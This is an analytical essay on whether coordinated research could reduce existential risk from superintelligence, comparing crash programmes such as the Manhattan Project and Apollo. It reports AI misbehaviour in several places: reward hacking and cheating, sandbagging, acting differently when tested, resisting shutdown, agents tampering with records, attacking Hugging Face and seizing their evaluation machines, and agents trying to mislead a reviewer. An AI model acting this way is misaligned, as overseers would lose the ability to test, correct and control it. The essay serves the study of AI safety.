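# Coordinated Global Research to Reduce the Existential Risk of Superintelligence

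## The question and how to judge an answer

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many researchers regard it as a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Many people have proposed a large, organised research effort to reduce this risk. Their models include the Manhattan Project (which built the atomic bomb), the Apollo moon landings, the particle physics laboratory CERN, the Human Genome Project and the United Nations' climate panel. Such an effort would lower the risk only under certain conditions, several of which are easy to take for granted.

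### What superintelligence is and why it could be dangerous

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the runaway improvement that would follow an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as Burden and colleagues (2023) recount in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower standard, met by AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*,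 suggest that superintelligence might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice.

The worry is about alignment rather than intelligence alone. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody is watching. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. They do this in large part by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a numerical reward. The reward only approximates what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. A deeper difficulty is that many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training, so good behaviour there does not show what the system will do elsewhere. More testing may not solve this, because Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often tell a test from real use and sometimes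 behave differently when tested.

The argument that a wrong goal could lead to catastrophe needs two further claims. One is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself bring better values. The other is instrumental convergence, the claim that having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal. Even a system with a harmless-looking goal, and no malice or consciousness, would then have a reason to resist its overseers. Drawing on work by Nate Soares and others, Burden and colleagues explain why an off switch is a limited safeguard. If the system's goals put too low a value on shutdown, it will resist, and if they put too high a value on it, the system has an incentive to make its overseers press the button. If the value is set so that the system is indifferent, it has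 an incentive to take large gambles and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

Critics dispute most of these steps. Some philosophers hold that a sufficiently intelligent being would arrive at sound moral values. Burden and colleagues note that much of the theory assumes a system that maximises some quantity, and that humans, the most generally intelligent species we know of, do not obviously work that way. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Optimists also argue that even a very strong AI would need people to build and run things in the physical world, and that earlier doomsday predictions, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, came to nothing because people adjusted. The Los Angeles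 Times set out their case in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Y2K is an odd example for optimists to use, though, because the adjustment was a large programme of repair, carried out in advance and to a fixed deadline.

### How likely, and how soon

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. Researchers gave a median estimate of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The Hungarian business site Portfolio.hu, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), advises caution because only one in ten of the people invited replied and staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. In a separate study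 that let more than 4,000 AI researchers answer in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a researcher can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about something else.

Some individuals give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, as the Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*. He said this was his personal view and that the risk from today's models is low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians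 obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) cites an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

These numbers are opinions about an event without precedent and deserve about as much weight as other opinions. It would also be a mistake to treat them as cumulative evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models also gave a median of 10%, but the models learned from human writing, in which that figure circulates. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years, but the study counted events far short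 of existential as catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Researchers disagree about timing too, perhaps even more. The AI Impacts respondents put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the full automation of every occupation, they gave 2098. The previous round, which Grace and colleagues (2024) published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had a similar gap, 2047 against 2116, so the wording of the question changes the date by more than half a century. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and Playtech.ro reported the results in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It found that 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is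 at the early end. The title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, places the intelligence explosion in 2027. Klainerman objects that impressive results do not by themselves demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) leave the question open in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, saying that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

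### Safety research and who pays for it

Safety research aims to make AI systems less dangerous. It includes alignment and methods for testing and monitoring systems. Capability research aims to make AI systems able to do more. The two differ in purpose, but research done for one purpose can also serve the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give answers like those they rate highly. This began as a way to make models do what people want, but it also made them perform better. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, cite it as a case of capability spillover, in which research meant to make AI systems safe also makes them more capable.

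Safety knowledge is a public good. Everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it, and one party's use doesn't reduce what is available to others, so it tends to be underfunded. In an invented example, a method costs $100 million to develop and would spare the world $1 billion in expected harm. A company whose owners and staff receive 2% of that benefit would gain $20 million, so it declines to fund the work. A small country that receives 5% would gain $50 million and also declines, even though the benefit to the world is ten times the cost. Both would prefer that someone else paid. A great power that receives 25% would come out ahead even if it paid the full cost alone, which is one reason to look to large governments for funding.

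The argument needs two qualifications. Companies pay for safety research that makes a product easier to sell, so the shortage should be worst in research that doesn't. A company can also keep a method secret, in which case the knowledge is not yet a public good, even though everyone shares in the protection if the method works.

Parties can avoid the problem by acting together, and Bucknall and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing so. In coordination, parties acknowledge shared views or agree on common goals, then pursue them independently and in parallel. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, in which 27 nations and the European Union affirmed a shared intent about AI without any joint work to carry it out. In collaboration, parties pursue the shared goal jointly, as the American and British AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI) did when they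 ran a joint testing exercise. A coordinated research effort is any research that several bodies plan, share or carry out together, and it can involve either. Collaboration exposes more of what each party knows, because people from different companies or countries work on the same thing.

### Five conditions and a formula

Extra research lowers the risk from superintelligence if the following hold.

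1. The problem can be solved. So far nobody has done it. Hubinger says that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and are not clearly on track to find one.
2. More effort solves it sooner. Some problems yield to money and staff, and others wait for an idea.
3. The solution arrives before superintelligence does. A thirty-year programme might be ample on one of the forecasts above and useless on another.
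4. Those who build the systems adopt it. Rendall and colleagues argue that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so adoption has a price, and a race between states would raise it. They cite a count from 2020 that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.
5. Capability spillover does not cancel the gain.

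A simple formula shows how the conditions fit together. Let r be the risk of existential catastrophe if no solution is in use, and q the smaller risk that remains if one is. Let S be the chance that a solution comes in time, and A the chance that the builders adopt it, given that it has come. The world then faces q with probability S × A, and r otherwise. Adding up the two cases and rearranging gives

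risk = r − (r − q) × S × A.

With r at 30% and q at 5%, the results are as follows. All the figures are invented.

| S | A | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 22.5% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 15% |

Research that raises S from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the risk by two and a half points. Getting every builder to adopt whatever solution appears lowers it by five, with no new discovery. Adoption has the larger effect here because A rises by 0.5 and S by only 0.2. An equal increase in S would lower the risk slightly more than one in A, because the two are multiplied and S starts lower. Combining the research with full adoption lowers the risk by ten points, more than the sum of the two separate reductions. If A is zero, raising S does not lower the risk.

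S and A also depend on different things. Finding a solution takes only one successful team, which can then share it with the others. Adoption depends on every builder of superintelligence, since a single one that doesn't use the solution may be enough to cause a catastrophe. An effort with brilliant scientists and three of the four leading developers on board could therefore have a high S but a low A.

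The first three conditions affect S, and the fourth is A itself. Spillover has no variable of its own and does harm by changing the others. If safety research also makes superintelligence arrive sooner, there is less time to find a solution, so S falls. Spillover may also raise r by putting stronger systems into a less prepared world. In the example, a rise in r from 30% to about 33.6% would cancel the entire gain from the move from 0.4 to 0.6.

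The survey figures estimate the left-hand side of the formula, not r. A researcher who answers 10% has presumably already allowed for the chance that somebody finds a solution and that companies use it. Williams's 70% assumes no regulation and no slowdown, so it is closer to r, though it too may allow for a technical solution. This difference may explain some of the disagreement between high and low estimates.

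The formula treats a solution as something one either has or lacks, whereas real methods will probably work on some systems and fail on others. S and A are also not independent, because a cheap solution will spread more readily than an expensive one, and a secret project might find an answer that its rivals never see or do not trust. The formula also has no term for a false solution, one that passes every test and then fails, which is a serious omission when systems can recognise tests. Rendall and colleagues warn that apparent success could make governments and companies complacent, in which case wide adoption of the wrong method would leave the world worse off than knowing it had no solution.

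Alignment does not remove every danger either. A system that faithfully serves its owner could help that owner seize power, and a race to build it could start a war. One can include such dangers in r and q, but then q may be much larger than 5%, and technical research will do little to shrink it. The formula also omits what people would give up for an effort, including the medical and economic benefits they would lose if it delayed useful AI. Nobody can measure any of the four quantities. This creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

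## Whether more research effort would make superintelligence safe sooner

More research would lower the risk from superintelligence only if the alignment problem can be solved and extra money and staff would help solve it sooner. Researchers disagree about both conditions, partly because they use "the alignment problem" to refer to different tasks.

### What the researchers would work on

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is the closest thing to an agreed list of tasks. More than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries discussed a draft of it. The document covers only technical research, which it divides into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development means building trustworthy systems from the start, by specifying what a system should do, designing it accordingly and verifying the result. Control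 means monitoring a system after its release and intervening when something goes wrong.

To assess risk, researchers need tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. Such a model may understate its dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. More realistic tests help until models get better at distinguishing them from real use. Measurement is unreliable even when a model hides nothing, because evaluations of an AI system's values can give very different results depending on simple details of the experiment.

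Some AI models have weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour) that anyone can download. An open problem in development is how to remove dangerous knowledge from these models, such as how to make a pathogen, so thoroughly that nobody can train it back in. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists this "tamper resistant unlearning" among its priorities. For now, the safeguard that is hardest to remove is keeping the dangerous material out of the training data.

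The difficulty in AI control is that developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, including in their safety evaluations. Someone has to verify the supervisors, but people cannot read everything the systems produce, and a second AI supervisor would also need to be verified.

The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, or preparing society for the failures and misuse that prevention misses. Its priorities also include sexual abuse images, users' mental health and the reliability of commercial AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). These are worth funding, but a large research effort could follow the agenda faithfully and still do little about superintelligence. According to the document, existing methods could also have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, developers failed to adopt a known solution, which is a problem with A in the formula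 above, not S.

### How far present methods go

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, the first titled *AI alignment: What's working and what's not*, and described the available fixes as "promising but partial". The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which republished the lectures, puts his view more bluntly, saying that nobody can yet count on any of them to work.

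His reasons start with how developers train models. Training rewards high scores, and models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat more cleverly, because they can only penalise cheating that someone detects. A model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by hiding its cheating better, and developers cannot reliably determine which it will learn.

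Christiano's main example dates from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents on computer-security tasks. The agents tampered with records, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and gained control of the computers running their own evaluation. He considers this close to the course an attempted AI takeover would follow. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

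Paul Christiano does not expect human feedback, his best-known invention, to be enough. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*, he calls it "extremely difficult to scale" and says it "will probably break down at some point". The method depends on people judging a model's work, and he predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. His centre is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

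The start-up Goodfire has developed a promising but partial fix for cheating by AI models. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the company gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training taught the models to look almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe, a small detector for concepts such as "cheating" in a model's internal activity, to penalise the behaviour during training. Goodfire says this sharply reduces cheating, but it has tried the technique only on models about 1/300 the size of the leading ones. It will also have to show that larger models do not learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

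Christiano's probabilities deserve less weight than his account of risk-assessment methods. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In a November interview, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk for the next year closer to 10% than to 1%. He says any such number is a subjective opinion. He also said in the interview that risk assessment is probably too immature to detect when things start to go wrong, which is one of his reasons for wanting development to slow down.

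### Why ten times the people may not mean a tenth of the time

Suppose a research task would take T years at the field's present size. Researchers must do a share s of the work in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before, and can divide the rest among as many people as they like. With N times the people, the task takes

time = sT + (1 − s)T/N.

Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law, which limits how much adding processors can speed up a program. The results below are for T = 20 and s = 0.4. These figures are illustrative, as nobody has measured either quantity for alignment.

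| People, relative to today | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 10 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 8.1 |
| no limit | 8 |

Doubling the size of the field saves six years, but expanding it from ten times its current size to a hundred times saves only about one. Tenfold effort would produce a solution just in time if superintelligence were ten years away, but no amount of effort would be enough if it were five years away. These results depend heavily on how much of the work is sequential. With tenfold effort, the solution takes 3.8 years if a tenth of the work is sequential and 16.4 years if four fifths is.

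Some steps in alignment research plausibly have to happen in order. Somebody must have an idea before others can test it, and researchers can only study the faults of the next generation of models once that generation exists. The formula overstates the benefit of a large budget in one respect, because newcomers need training and the people who train them have less time for research. But it also treats the work as a single fixed task, which understates the benefit, since a larger field can pursue several approaches at once and improve the odds that one succeeds. Those better odds are probably a stronger argument for expansion than speed is, particularly for a field that had only about 600 full-time researchers in 2025.

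### Whether anyone can solve it

Optimists think ordinary engineering will solve alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* recounts the economics blogger Nicholas Decker's comparison to aviation safety. No grand theory explains why aeroplanes crash. When engineers find that metal fatigue caused a crash, they require inspections and move on to the next fault. Decker expects AI to go the same way, and doubts that researchers would find anything deep during a period set aside for alignment research unless they could work with the systems in question.

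Recent experience gives this view some support. Researchers once worried about how to get human values into a machine that learned everything by trial and error in simulated environments. Modern language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives them a good understanding of those values. Progress has also come in steps, so developers can correct one model's faults before they build the next. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, makes this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment.

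Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replies to Decker with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and becomes the slave of demons who are strong but think very slowly. They beat him when he makes mistakes or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. Their records show that every fault has been patched, but Decker's good behaviour depended on his being weak, and the copies won't be. Unlike an aeroplane with metal fatigue, Decker has a reason to hide his faults from an inspector. The optimists can answer that Decker arrived in Hell with wishes of his own, whereas a trained model need not resent anybody. Still, the story illustrates that patching a system's faults cannot establish why it is behaving well.

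If engineering works by iteration, part of the work must be done in sequence, because each round needs a new model and experience of its faults. Ten times the staff will not make the rounds ten times shorter. Even if the optimists are right that the problem is tractable, a large research effort might not solve it much sooner.

Other objections hold that funding would arrive before anyone knows how to spend it, because researchers do not agree on what they are trying to produce. The 2025 Singapore document states that researchers use key terms in different senses, and it offers its own definitions only to avoid confusion. Experiments on how training generalises suggest that the problem goes beyond vocabulary. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a 2025 study in which Owain Evans and others trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code. The model became immoral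 in general, recommending theft as a way to make money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, the company's AI model, on the worst tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. That model cheated whenever it expected a grade but otherwise behaved about as well as the ordinary version. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers presented the request as a graded task.

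In a mature science, researchers would have predicted which kind of training spreads and which stays contained. Here, both results came from experiments that somebody had to fund. But an immature science can still benefit from funding. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, and the engines helped prompt the theory. The objection seems to me stronger against a programme with one fixed plan than against research in general, since a funder who does not know which concept is right can support researchers with different ones.

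The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky worries instead that developers will get no second try. They can practise only on systems too weak to overpower anyone. When they apply their methods to the first system strong enough to do so, the conditions will be new, and if the methods fail, nobody will be able to correct them. One success would not end the danger. If, for illustration, a method had a 95% chance of working on each new generation of such systems, it would have about a 60% chance of working on ten generations in a row.

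Garriga-Alonso replies that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. Models are expensive to build, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth, so people can learn from many failures. People survived the Hugging Face attack and studied it, which fits his account. Christiano thinks that a similar incident with a much stronger model could be hard to recover from, and Mowshowitz suspects that many people reject his argument at this point. Much depends on whether progress stays smooth. In November Christiano put the chance of a sustained acceleration, with AI improving AI, at about two thirds, up from a half two months earlier, though he has low confidence in the data, according to Infobae. Faster progress would leave less time to learn from each failure and make each new model a bigger step from the last.

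Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that no amount of research can solve the problem in general. He relies partly on mathematical limits such as Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property. He also argues that people cannot fully predict a system smarter than they are, because anyone who could foresee all its decisions would have to be equally smart. Finally, whatever verifies the system needs verifying too.

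The usual reply is that the theorem concerns all possible programs, and developers need only one safe one. Engineers can write a particular program in a way that lets them prove things about it, as they have for the core of an operating system. People might also know that a system will stay within certain limits without predicting exactly what it will do, just as a spectator can be confident that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without foreseeing a single move. These replies show that the impossibility is unproven, but they don't show that a solution exists. Developers train their models rather than writing them with proofs in mind, and nobody has a formal definition of "what people intend" to prove anything about. If Yampolskiy is right, S is zero, and the most useful thing research could do is establish this early enough for people to stop.

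Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the 2026 Singapore document, told Shapira in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE* that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals. He worries less about rogue machines than about a handful of companies with extremely powerful ones, and alignment makes a machine more useful to whoever owns it. He objects to the goal itself, so his objection would apply even if research were fast and certain to succeed.

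### A trial of automated researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research themselves, a shortage of people would matter less. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) examined whether models could speed up this work. Its agents studied how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one, and Anthropic reported that they outperformed human researchers. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

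The experiment covered ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), power seeking and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model of roughly two to seven billion parameters. The agents read a survey of the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. They shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard, and continued until they stopped improving or reached 48 hours.

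A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 closes half the gap. For each failure, the researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and then takes a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 60%. This discouraged agents from concentrating on one test. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities and kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents.

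The human side was 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way.

The agents found methods that helped with each of the ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method on each leaderboard also beat the original model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven failures that people worked on, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting from a human idea did not help the agents much, as thirty runs that did so performed about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

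Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could test their methods and try again, while the human researchers submitted plans without seeing any scores. The automated result is also the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates its score. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers, and Anthropic puts the best automated method only 20% ahead of the best human proposal. The participants also may not have been the strongest researchers in the field.

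The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. Nearly all of their methods against sycophancy (98%) used one published technique. In a single test, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%. The study is therefore better evidence of how well machines can search among known ideas than of whether they can supply the missing concepts.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and reached a score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This is closer to the situation that matters, where a weaker system has to align a stronger one. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score.

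### Whether chips replace people, and who checks the work

Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, excluding the chips on which it trains models, and that a human researcher costs $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, while one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200. At these prices, a funder who wants a larger N can buy computing power instead of waiting for universities to train people.

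Unlike extra researchers, faster ones could also shorten the sequential part of the work. In the earlier illustration, tenfold effort takes 9.2 years. If agents did every step four times as fast, it would take 2.3 years. But thinking faster does not shorten the wait for training runs and new models. If that wait accounts for four of the eight sequential years, the total is 5.3 years. Chen and colleagues expect such waiting to become a problem, because their experiments lasted half an hour, whereas harder failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

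Automation speeds up capability research as well. Christiano says evidence from Anthropic and METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, is consistent with the pace of AI progress having roughly doubled over six to twelve months. Suppose alignment needs twelve more years and superintelligence is ten years away. Doubling the speed of both would shorten these times to six and five years, so the solution would still come a year too late. Safety research has to speed up more than capability research, but the two compete for the same chips. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks a lack of compute limits AI research more than it limits mathematics. A safety effort that relies on automated researchers would therefore need a guaranteed supply of compute, most sensibly from the companies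 that already own it.

People would still have to check the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe three ways automated alignment could fail. The agents might sabotage the research, or they might find no solution, in which case everyone would at least know. The authors are most concerned about the third, which could happen even if the agents had no bad intentions. Much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system they had failed to align. The formula for risk leaves out this kind of false solution.

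Chen and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by choosing failures with benchmarks, so they could use a score rather than someone's judgement to tell whether a method worked. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to research without such a measure. Leike hopes to get round the problem by first building a model that people can trust to do alignment research as well as they do. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he concedes that nobody is ready to align systems smarter than people, but considers building this model "much easier". The model could then help align smarter systems, provided that people can tell when it is trustworthy.

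The August study offers limited evidence on this. Its monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of them the agent resubmitted the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, and warns that future models may not.

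## A national crash programme on the model of the Manhattan Project or Apollo

A crash programme is an urgent project with one goal, a deadline and nearly unlimited public money. The usual models, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, are both American. In AI, people have given the name "Manhattan Project" to two different plans, one to make the technology safe and one to win a race to build it.

### How the two programmes worked

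President Franklin Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an atomic bomb in January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the project under General Leslie Groves. Nobody knew which of two bomb fuels would be easier to produce, so the army paid for both, enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and making plutonium at Hanford, Washington. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the bombs, and its scientists tested one successfully in July 1945.

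In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) used a once-secret personnel report to trace the project's growth from little more than a plan on paper in late 1942 to 125,310 employees 22 months later. Workers left constantly (a fifth of Hanford's construction workforce every month), so he estimates that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. Los Alamos and its related sites never employed more than a couple of thousand people at once.

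Most workers did not know what they were making, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. Congress knew little more. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) recounts that the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting the sites, and that congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944. Planners had expected to spend about $148 million from 1942 to 1944. The actual figure was about $1.3 billion, according to accounts that a reader posted under Wellerstein's article. The project still had more than 1,500 leaks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014).

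Apollo operated in public and mostly through private companies. Lambright's *Managing America to the Moon* describes three men at the top of NASA. James Webb dealt with the president and Congress, the physicist Hugh Dryden took a special interest in science, and the engineer Robert Seamans acted as general manager. Below them, an Office of Manned Space Flight directed three large centres, which supervised the contractors. Webb said that 90–95% of the money went outside government. He also sent personal consultants, his "scouts", around the system to warn him early of problems. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports 376,700 contractor employees in 1965, ten times as many as in 1960.

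| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| First approval to first success | January 1942 to July 1945 | May 1961 to July 1969 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Workforce at its peak | about 125,000 | about 400,000 |

The workforce figures are a poor guide to how many scientists a crash programme needs. Most of the Manhattan Project's employees outside Los Alamos built and ran plants, and the nearest equivalent in AI is compute. If the number of full-time AI safety researchers grew from the 600 or so of 2025 to 2,000, roughly the size of wartime Los Alamos, a solution would take 11.6 years instead of 20 under the assumptions of the earlier illustration.

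### What both had at the start

Alignment researchers have no body of theory comparable to the one that the Manhattan Project and Apollo started with. Physicists had done most of the basic science before the Manhattan Project began. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, including the principles of fission. The remaining problems were mainly in engineering, such as separating the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction from the common form. NASA likewise knew from its own studies that a moon landing was feasible, although rockets, heat-resistant materials and computers all had to improve.

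Success in both projects was also easy to recognise. The first test explosion showed that the bomb worked, and the astronauts' return from the moon left little doubt that Apollo had succeeded. Success in aligning a superintelligence would be harder to recognise, because an aligned system and a misaligned one that behaves well until it has a chance to do otherwise could produce identical results in every test.

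Finally, each programme had one customer, the US government, which paid for the technology and used it. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* quotes researchers who add that neither project needed large numbers of firms and individuals to adopt its results. Alignment research does depend on adoption (A in the formula for risk), and a government that runs its own project cannot impose a method on builders abroad.

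The United States has run a large research programme without these advantages. After the oil crises of the 1970s, it spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on energy technology over 35 years, more than it had spent on either the Manhattan Project or Apollo. It wanted energy to be clean, affordable and reliable at once, and the technology had to appeal to private buyers. The Congressional Research Service notes that people have generally viewed this effort as less successful than the other two. Lower annual funding could also explain the difference, because energy research never received more than about 0.1% of GDP, a quarter of what the crash programmes received in their peak years.

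### Hammond's project for safety

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), Samuel Hammond proposed a joint venture between the American government and the leading AI companies. It would have five core functions:

1. Bring the heads of the companies together to disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety protocols and prevent an arms race.
2. Use their expertise to build secure government data centres with an "air gap", meaning no connection to outside networks.
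3. Compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in those data centres.
4. Give academics and other outside scientists access to large models so that they can study how the models work inside.
5. Provide computing for the government's own AI, partly as a hedge against corporate power.

Hammond sorted AI development into three tiers. Companies could continue low-risk work freely, which he thought covered almost all existing products. For models somewhat more powerful than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, companies would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in the government's data centres.

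Hammond's boldest proposal was that the government should build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies. He saw this as the only way to learn what such models can do years before companies build them. Companies have little reason to pay for a training run that will not yield a product, but a government could fund one. Its researchers could then study the models in isolation, looking for deception or power-seeking, and even train models to behave badly on purpose. Hammond also wanted to employ many people in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain the 307,200 artificial neurons of the much older GPT-2, only about 1,000 of the explanations accounted for at least 80% of a neuron's behaviour.

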